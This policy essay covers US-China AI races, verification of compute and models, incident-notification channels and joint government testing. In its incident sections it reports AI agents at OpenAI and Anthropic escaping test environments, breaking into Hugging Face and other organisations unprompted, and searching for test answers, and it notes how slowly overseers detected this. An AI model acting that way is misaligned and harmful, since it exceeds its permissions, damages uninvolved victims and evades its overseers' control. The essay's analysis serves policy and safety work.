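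With a lead of *D* = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%. The leader cannot raise its safety level to 0.5 without risking defeat, because the laggard could then win with a safety level of nearly 0.3, which it prefers to the 0.25 it would get from the leader's success. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the probability of disaster drops to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while enmity stays at 0.5 has the same effect.

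When capabilities are public, a wide gap between the two states is safer than a narrow one. If the states are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain, even if they hardly dislike each other. This result is hard to believe, and it arises because the smallest advantage in score wins the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered racers who know less. In their private case, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. Weak states then cut corners because they expect to need the speed, while strong ones can relax. With no information, a state does not know even its own capability. The model draws each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and a high μ means that capability matters more than corner-cutting. For two racers, the paper's formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

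| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These figures average over every gap that could arise, so they can't be compared with the 60% for one known gap. Complete ignorance is the safest condition throughout, but governments can't choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought it roughly described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now measure their models constantly, so governments can choose only between private and public information, and either can be the more dangerous.

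When μ is high, public information is more dangerous than private information because it makes a reckless winner more likely. If capabilities are private, a reckless state wins only if both states happen to be weak. If capabilities are public, two strong states will also race recklessly when they are close in capability, which is more likely than both being weak.

### How much a small lead is worth

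Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the state with the highest score always wins. In their version, a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. If *k* is 0.2, the higher-scoring state wins 73% of the time when *m* is 5, and 98% of the time when *m* is 20.

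Whether openness lowers the danger depends heavily on how much luck affects who wins. In an example with very high enmity (0.9), public information was riskier than private information when *m*, which is higher when luck matters less, was above 6, and safer when it was below 6. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so close rivals who can see each other have less reason to do it. A state that cannot see its rival may gamble because it wrongly fears that it is far behind, or keep racing because it doesn't realise that it has no hope of winning.

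Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. The paper suggests that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so ignorance cannot have been the only cause.

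Their example of openness between close rivals is the space race, which the Soviet Union set off by launching the satellite Sputnik in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. The rocket that carried Sputnik was the same type as the new missiles, so it is hard to tell whether Washington was responding to the visible satellite or the hidden missiles. South Africa is a clearer case, because it built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, although the secrecy would hardly have reassured its neighbours had they known about the weapons.

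For AI, the important question is how decisive a small lead would be (*m*). Chinese models have followed American ones by several months for years, and no lead has yet ended the contest. That suggests *m* is low, in which case openness helps. But if AI systems take over most AI research, each improvement a leader makes could speed up the next until nobody else can catch up. Governments that expect this will behave as if *m* is high, and the most dangerous thing for them to learn could then be that they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated talk of rapid, certain progress can itself add to the risk.

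A wide gap can also raise the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, presents another model, in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. A bitter and capable laggard may use a technology despite its risks. In the basic race model, only the winner can cause an AI disaster, but in reality several countries can. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness count as well, both sides took fewer precautions, because each gained less from its own care.

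### Proving compliance without exposing weakness

The race models assume that states know the truth about each other. In practice somebody has to reveal it, and doing so can be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger explains why states so seldom limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for all of them.

Suppose one state promises not to build a weapon and another sends inspectors to check. Inspections must be thorough enough to make cheating likely to fail, or the inspecting state will not believe the promise. But inspectors also see other things, such as weak defences or low stocks of shells. If they see too much, their government may do better by attacking or by arming itself than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the least inspection that would deter cheating reveals no more than the inspected state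 can safely show. Coe and Vaynman calculate that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because they would have revealed its military weakness, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on British help against Germany, so exposing that weakness might have frightened France as well as encouraging Germany.

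Iraq had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites were often Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war if they had not also threatened Saddam's security. That is a bold conclusion, since Washington had other reasons to want him gone, but the case shows how a state that has given up its weapons can still appear to be hiding them.

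American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles without exposing their most secret factories. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The final arrangement gave inspectors much less access, but it still gave both sides enough information, though not perfect knowledge. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

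Coe and Vaynman think agreements should be easier if a neutral body does the inspecting, if satellites or other sensors can do it from a distance, or if the countries are open societies with few secrets near the sites. Remote sensing helps a little with AI, since large data centres use so much electricity and land that they are hard to hide. It is less clear which neutral body Washington and Beijing would both trust with access to their best models.

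### Four things a government could disclose

AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because the same model weights can serve a hospital and an army. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to restrict the military ones without losing the rest. Frontier models are an extreme case, so what a government discloses about them heavily affects how much it reassures rivals and how much it gives away.

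Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from its power supply, but they can't tell what its chips are doing. Declaring the total number of chips would reveal little about any particular model. It would mostly confirm that the United States has several times as much computing power as China, a wide gap that is reassuring under the simple race model. China would have more to lose from such a declaration, because an honest total would include smuggled chips, and an inspector who saw them might help Washington trace the suppliers.

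**Evaluation results.** Test scores come closest to revealing *D*, the gap in the race model, so publishing them carries the same dangers as revealing the gap. They can calm a rival that wrongly thinks it is far behind, or spur on one that discovers it is nearly level. Detailed results may also teach attackers which methods work. As with the missile sensor, a government could disclose less by saying only whether a model has passed an agreed danger level, such as being able to shut down a power grid unaided. Even this would give something away, just as rivals learned from the NSA's notice about cryptography that there were weaknesses to look for, although it did not name the affected methods.

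Safety methods seem the easiest thing to share, but the benefit depends on how much they also help the laggard catch up. A small extension of the race model shows this. Suppose a new method halves the speed that a state must give up for each unit of safety. The leader's safety level then becomes *D*/(0.5*e*), and in the earlier example it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, cutting the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%. But if the method also makes the laggard's models more capable and halves the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls back to 0.4. Methods for keeping intruders away from a model's weights probably help safety much more than capability, while methods for making a model follow long instructions faithfully may help both.

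A leader could also share some discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue a different, dangerous kind of technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes this arrangement, which resembles the nuclear bargain in which countries without bombs get help with civilian reactors. When the rewards of winning are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. The leader also has to know whether the laggard is keeping its promise.

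Publishing a model's weights is the most convincing disclosure about it, because outsiders can run their own tests, but it cannot be undone. If the leader published its best weights, the laggard would catch up at once, and the race model suggests that the two nearly equal rivals would then compete hardest over the next model. A laggard that publishes its weights gives the leader much less. China's open-weight models have let American testers check the models' capabilities without closing the gap between leader and laggard. But they have also brought other developers closer to the front, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race with public information becomes more dangerous as the number of competitors grows.

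Rivals can learn little about a government's intentions from published model weights. Companies publish weights to win customers, and a hostile government would have no reason to stop them. Rivals also learn nothing from them about the models that the country keeps to itself.

A leading government that wants to reassure a rival would do better to start by sharing its security methods and total computing power than its model weights or detailed scores. The order might be different if it wants to protect other countries from an attack that is already possible, because those countries need to know about the danger even if a rival learns something from the warning.

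### Counting chips and operations

Any of these disclosures would be more useful if a rival could check it. The most detailed plans for checking concern computing power, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. The system is meant to support a ban, but governments could use much of it just to check that each other's declarations are honest.

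The proposal measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict enough to forbid anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues kept the same limits in a shorter version they presented at a conference in 2026.

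To enforce them, governments would follow these steps:

1. Each country declares its AI chips, and the others compare the declaration with sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports and tips from whistleblowers.
2. Owners move any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored data centre. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Officials track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can divert them on the way.
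4. Inspectors at the data centres check whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones.
5. If a government suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a special inspection.

The 16-chip limit is sensible, but it solves only part of the problem. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly five years to reach the banned level, though only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. The greater problem is finding the chips that already exist, especially those smuggled into China. One per cent of the smuggled chips, or about 6,600 H100s by Epoch AI's middle estimate, could pass the banned level in under five days if they worked together in one hidden building. The estimate is so uncertain that a declaration could leave out that many chips and its totals would still look honest.

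Inspectors would also face Coe and Vaynman's problem. Scher and colleagues want them to have continuing physical access to the chips at first, but acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. The chips may hold a company's most valuable weights or a customer's medical records. For the longer term, they propose a tamper-resistant mechanism on the chip that would show what kind of work it was doing. This would resemble the missile sensor, but the governments would still have to develop it and persuade each other that it had no hidden weakness. A Chinese official would have good reason to wonder whether to trust a reporting device inside a chip that an American company had designed.

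Even a perfect count of chips and operations would leave much unchecked. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a limit that is safe today may not be safe in two years. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research for this reason and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions, which is much harder than counting hardware. Inspectors would also have trouble distinguishing training a model from running it, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successes, and much of that work looks like ordinary use.

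No current method can show that a government has disclosed its best model, or that nobody has kept an extra copy of a model's weights. A tester can confirm a model's score but cannot rule out a stronger model on another server. A government that wants to reassure a rival can therefore prove a fair amount about its large data centres, but much less about the models it has already built in them. Shared tests can also reveal what the testers are looking for.

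## Notifying other governments of AI incidents

A government that cannot prove which models its companies have built can still tell other countries when one of those models causes harm. An incident channel is a permanent line of communication between named offices for these reports and any follow-up questions. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set one up, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. That summer, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. OpenAI took ten days to notice.

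### From a company's alarm to a foreign government

A warning has to pass through several hands:

1. A company notices that its model has done something harmful, or a victim notices an attack.
2. The company or the victim tells its own government.
3. Officials work out whether people abroad are in danger and decide whether to tell another government.
4. A duty office sends a short message in an agreed form.
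5. The receiving office acknowledges the message, passes it to people who understand it and sends back questions.
6. The sender answers, corrects early mistakes and reports when the danger is over. Experts from both countries may later review what happened.

If each of the first five steps works 80% of the time, and failures at different steps are independent, only about a third of warnings will reach someone who can use them.

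The first two steps are a bigger problem for AI than for missiles, because an AI company may tell its government nothing. American federal law does not require developers to report incidents with internal models, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. California does require reports of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, New York allows about 72 hours for reporting, and China demands rapid reports of serious incidents, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice have between 2 and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, and must then send an update every four weeks until they resolve it, according to the Future of Life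 Institute (2025), a campaign group.

### Hotlines and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his cables by telegraph messenger, and later recalled praying that the man would not stop on the way. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) retells this story to explain why Washington and Moscow opened a direct line in 1963.

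The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated, which gave leaders time to think and left an exact record. Operators tested the line every hour by sending each other harmless text. Leaders used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war and several later crises. A 1971 agreement required each government to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war.

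The United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Duty officers there work day and night and exchange messages in fixed formats. Under an agreement signed that May, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, along with the launch area and the expected area of impact. The centres also carried more than 25,000 notifications under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear forces, between 2011 and early 2023, an average of almost six a day. Russia then suspended the treaty but said it would keep sending launch notices.

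States have kept notifying each other of missile launches because an unannounced launch could look like the start of a war. The sender also knows the date in advance and gives away little by announcing it, since the other side's satellites will see the launch anyway. AI accidents can't be announced in advance, and many leave no trace that a foreign government could detect.

A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Moscow weeks in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but nobody told the Russian radar crews. When they saw the rocket on 25 January 1995, they took it for a possible missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Similarly, a foreign ministry could receive a warning about an AI system and fail to pass it on to the engineers who run a power grid.

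The closest precedent for AI is a 2013 arrangement under which the United States and Russia use the nuclear centres for messages about cyber incidents. Its best-known message was a warning rather than an accident report, sent by the Obama administration in October 2016 to tell Russia not to interfere in the American presidential election.

### The calls China did not answer

China and the United States have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces since 2008. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describe how badly these have worked. Calls on the hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the military link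 when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or in February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even when both sides are willing, a call on this link needs 48 hours' notice.

The link has been useful at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the link to promise his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl counts this as a success, while accepting that secrecy makes it hard to judge how well hotlines work. This call was easier to take than the others because it did not follow deaths caused by an American plane or bomb.

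Chinese officials may leave calls unanswered because nobody wants to speak before the top leadership has agreed on a position. They may also want to show anger, or they may fear that reliable crisis lines would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. Written notices would help with the first problem, since an official can read a message without speaking for the country. China has also shown that it can send notices. In September 2024 it told the United States in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific, although it is not a party to the 1988 agreement.

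### Four designs

Ruhl proposes that the two governments either open a new line for AI or agree to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. The discussions would cover both military and civilian systems, including cases such as an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Ruhl also suggests following the 1971 agreement by giving notice of major training runs. This would be much harder to secure, because a rival could learn from the notices how fast a company was moving, and because the American reporting rule that Ruhl took as a model ended when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

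In the same month as Ruhl's article, a group of policy researchers proposed coordinated disclosure, which starts before anything has gone wrong. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a repair. The scheme applies this practice to dangerous AI capabilities. A developer or outside researcher who finds one reports it to a coordinator in the US government, who passes the serious reports to agencies and companies that can prepare defences. For instance, if a developer found that its model could break into power stations, the operators could use the model to find and repair their own weak points before it was released. The scheme doesn't extend to other countries, but the coordinator would be well placed to decide which reports they need.

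Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary, civilian channel between the United States and China that would be narrower than a general hotline and carry only technical facts. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft of models, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and unintended effects across borders. Three tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. The framework draws on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, makes between sharing information (which is continuous and often informal), formally reporting an incident to a designated authority, and responding to one. After the two governments agreed on a notification mechanism, IAPS published a follow-up memo recommending a standard written template for serious incidents.

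The other IAPS design, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a standing body that would meet regularly to agree on definitions, share information about risks and domestic rules, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would lead subgroups that include technical officials, company representatives and cyber security specialists. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. This precedent is only partly encouraging, since the officers have met for decades but China suspended the meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

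| Design | What prompts contact | Who takes part | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (Ruhl) | Accidents and strange behaviour, perhaps also large training runs | Senior officials of both countries | Included |
| Coordinated disclosure | Discovery of a dangerous capability | Developers, one government's coordinator, defenders | Not the focus |
| Notification channel (Elmgren and Koh) | An urgent incident, plus routine exchanges | Civilian agencies of both countries | Civilian hosts only |
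| Standing dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | Regular meetings, and reviews after incidents | Officials, companies and specialists | Included, partly through existing defence talks |

The channel and the standing dialogue depend on each other. Without meetings, officials would have to work out during an emergency what a message meant.

### The escape of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers, disclosed that an AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out of this environment and searched for the answers to the test. Covino and colleagues call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved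 organisation entirely on their own.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date | What happened | Who understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission | The team, but not the leaders who later handle the July alarm |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing | Nobody sees the wider problem |
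| 9 July | Agents enter an outside system | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Hugging Face, but not who is behind it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

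People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that somebody had alerted the FBI to the attack before OpenAI noticed anything, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The White House was following the case by 23 July, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it would continue to directly notify the companies that own such services. At least some governments worked from the published news, such as Thailand's, whose cyber security team summarised OpenAI's update in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026).

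An incident channel would have added almost nothing to the warning itself. If OpenAI had told Washington on 20 July and officials had taken a day to decide, foreign governments would have heard on 21 July, the same day as everyone else. No agreement between states could have produced a warning in the ten days before the alert, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

A channel would have been more useful for asking questions. Between 16 and 21 July, the attack was public knowledge but nobody had publicly identified its source. Any government with organisations that relied on Hugging Face could have asked the US government whether an American developer's tests might explain the attack. US officials could then have asked the few companies with capable enough models, which might have revealed the source several days sooner.

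The delay would have been much more dangerous if the agents had instead entered the network of, say, a Chinese hospital group. Investigators in Beijing would have found a fast, skilful attack coming from American computers, and an American intelligence agency would have been the obvious suspect. If Washington had told them when the activity began, which systems it touched and that OpenAI had stopped it, they would have had a second explanation to check against their own records.

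Those notified of an incident may also need help responding to it. Covino and colleagues note that the safeguards on leading commercial models hindered Hugging Face while it was defending itself, because those models restrict work that looks like hacking. It used open-weight models for part of its investigation instead. OpenAI later gave it special access, but a hospital in a rival country could hardly expect the same.

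Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes on the same day in August. *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers another disclosure in late September.

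In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In early December it was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the escapes, partly because the Act exempts research.

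A notification should include, in its first lines, whether anyone in Europe was affected, but the Commission was asking about this three months after the attack. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped the Commission.

### What to report, and how fast

The Chinese announcement of the September agreement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers only to "AI-related incidents", which could mean almost anything. Elmgren and Koh define an incident more narrowly, as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the year's most revealing AI accidents, probably doesn't meet this definition, because the company stopped it with its own staff. Covino and colleagues think it also fell below the reporting thresholds in California,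 Illinois and New York, so it might not have triggered an emergency message under any of these rules.

Lowering the reporting threshold for every kind of incident would swamp the people who read the notices. If developers had 1,000 minor escapes a year and ten of them mattered abroad, an office that forwarded them all would send 99 useless notices for every useful one. Companies that fear punishment for staying silent will tend to report too much. It makes more sense to send urgent notices only for dangers still in progress and to collect near misses in a regular summary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also considers near misses and voluntary reports alongside mandatory thresholds.

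A threshold also has to depend on facts that somebody knows at the time. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers work only if it is clear who holds which data at each point. A rule requiring OpenAI to report whenever its agents entered a foreign system would have failed in July, because OpenAI did not know they had entered any system. Hugging Face knew it was under attack, so victims also need a way to trigger a notification.

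Most existing deadlines are too long for incidents involving AI agents. If OpenAI had taken the full 72 hours New York allows, counted from its alert on 19 July, and officials had taken another day to notify other governments, those governments would have heard on 23 July, two days after the company disclosed the incident publicly. The longest deadline in the EU code would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 3 August. A call on the Defense Telephone Link requested on 11 July, when the agents first broke into Hugging Face, would have taken place on 13 July, as the attack was ending.

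The first message to other governments should go out within hours, even if officials can report little more than what is happening and whom to contact. Some of it will be wrong. OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it had never meant to release that model. The difference would have mattered to a rival government trying to guess what OpenAI would sell next. Officials will send early messages more readily if both sides expect corrections and do not treat them as proof of lying.

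### Who sends it, and what they leave out

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, as it does for the nuclear centre, and that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, provide technical help. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are especially likely to break down when relations worsen.

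One drawback is that the officers most likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack would hear about it second-hand. Russian radar crews should have been warned that way in 1995, but the warning did not reach them. The American nuclear centre deals with this by having a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh would make the deputy of an AI centre someone from CAISI. That makes sense because the centre needs someone who understands the models, but it would also need someone from the armed forces.

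The agencies that host the channel must have the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if no agency can test models, set thresholds and authorise the next step, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process". American officials would need the developer's help to answer many Chinese questions about an incident, so the developer's engineers need to be on call too.

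Elmgren and Koh would keep claims about who was behind an attack out of the channel. This should make officials more willing to open the messages, but the rule will be hard to follow in the first hours, when an accident, a crime and a spying operation can look alike. A government should at least be able to ask whether an attack might come from a company's test without accusing anyone. If it concludes that the other state ordered the attack, it can complain through a different channel.

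Most of the information a defender needs is not very secret. The notifying government can describe how to recognise the activity, when it started and whether it has stopped, and leave out the model's weights, its test scores and the details of its technique. Notification is harder when the incident involves a flaw in widely used software that nobody has repaired yet. OpenAI's agents found such a flaw, and the company reported it to the software's maker. If Washington had explained the flaw to Beijing first, it would have given Chinese intelligence a way into American companies. A government gives away less if it advises the other side to restrict the product until a repair is ready.

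### Alerts that are withheld, faked or used for blame

Governments will withhold some alerts, since no notification system forces them to send any. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information about new risks from their products. The review covers only what companies tell the public, and the Chinese government may know a good deal that Chinese firms do not publish. The finding is therefore better evidence that outsiders would struggle to tell when China had withheld an alert than that China would send none in return for American alerts.

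How tempted a government is to stay silent about an incident depends largely on how likely the other side is to find out. Suppose the other side has a chance *q* of detecting the incident by itself, *S* is the harm to the government of then being taken for the attacker, and *E* is the harm of owning up at the start. The expected harm from silence is *q* × *S*, so a selfish government will own up only if *q* is greater than *E*/*S*. If being taken for the attacker is five times as harmful as owning up, the government will disclose the incident whenever the chance of detection is above 20%. If lawsuits and embarrassment triple the harm of owning up, that threshold rises to 60%. Intrusions into foreign networks will often be likely enough to be detected to meet the threshold, but a dangerous capability that has never left the laboratory will not, so an incident channel is a poor way to learn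 about unreleased models.

A third party might forge an alert, so the channel needs its own encrypted line, codes and regular tests. A government might also invent a danger to make its rival shut something down, but the rival can check its own systems first and need not obey. The most worrying case is a government passing off its own spying operation as an AI accident.

Suppose Chinese officials find an intrusion from American computers and think there is a 30% chance that it was an accident. They expect Washington to report 80% of real accidents. They also expect it to falsely claim an accident in only 10% of deliberate attacks, because admitting to an intrusion helps the victim fix the vulnerability. If Washington says the intrusion was an accident, the chance that it was one rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. Such claims become less convincing the more often governments use them to excuse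 attacks. If Washington made them for 60% of its attacks, the same message would raise the chance only to 36%.

Under the same assumptions, having a channel also creates a danger. If no message arrives, the other government's estimate of the chance that the incident was an accident falls from 30% to about 9%, so silence suggests a deliberate act. In July 2026, American officials would have been silent for days because OpenAI had not noticed what its own agents were doing. It would help if the two governments agreed not to treat silence in the first week as evidence, and to accept "we do not know yet" as an answer.

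Fear of blame may be the biggest obstacle, because it affects companies as well as governments. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 American state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the attack (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A company facing these risks might disclose less about its next incident.

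In American aviation, pilots who make an unintentional mistake can report it within ten days to NASA, which does not regulate them, and usually avoid a penalty from their regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. AI developers could get similar protection for near misses, but it would be hard to justify for an attack that harmed people who had nothing to do with the test.

Governments could agree that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. The victim could still ask for compensation, and the sender would still have to explain why it allowed the test. But a government that knows of a danger and says nothing, as Albania did in the Corfu Channel case, can end up in a worse legal position than one that sends a warning.

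## Joint testing of AI models by governments

When one government warns another about a dangerous AI model, or promises that a model is safe, the other usually has no way to check. Joint testing could help because it lets official testers from two or more countries evaluate a model with shared methods or access and see the evidence themselves. Allies have done this since 2024, mostly with models that anyone could download. The United States and China have so far only planned an exchange on testing practice.

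### Four levels of joint testing

| Level | What the governments do | What a partner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Exchange tasks, software or advice | What the other side worries about and how well it tests |
| Testing separately | Run the same test on their own and compare scores | How the other side's testers work, and how well the model does |
| Testing one model together | Divide up the work and read the same records | The model's answers and mistakes, step by step |
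| Access before release | Let foreign testers use an unreleased model | What the model can do before the public knows, and often how its safeguards work |

How much a test reveals depends heavily on the model. Two governments that separately test an open-weight model learn little about it from each other that they couldn't have found out alone. If each tests its own best secret model and reports the score, they learn how far apart their models are, which can make a race more dangerous.

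Even sharing methods carries some risk, because a rival's developers can use a good test of hacking ability as a training target. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold test questions about weapons or hacking, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.

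### The network's three exercises

Ten government testing bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

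The network has published three joint exercises:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed, mostly open-weight |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, a multilingual test | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud and data leaks by agents, hacking |

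The testers in the first exercise chose old, easy tests to find out whether they would get the same results. At first they didn't. On the school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute gave Llama 89.9% and the American one gave it 96.4%, although the Americans put their margin of error at only half a percentage point. The two institutes and their British counterpart then read each other's code and records. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes' programs extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once the testers had removed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

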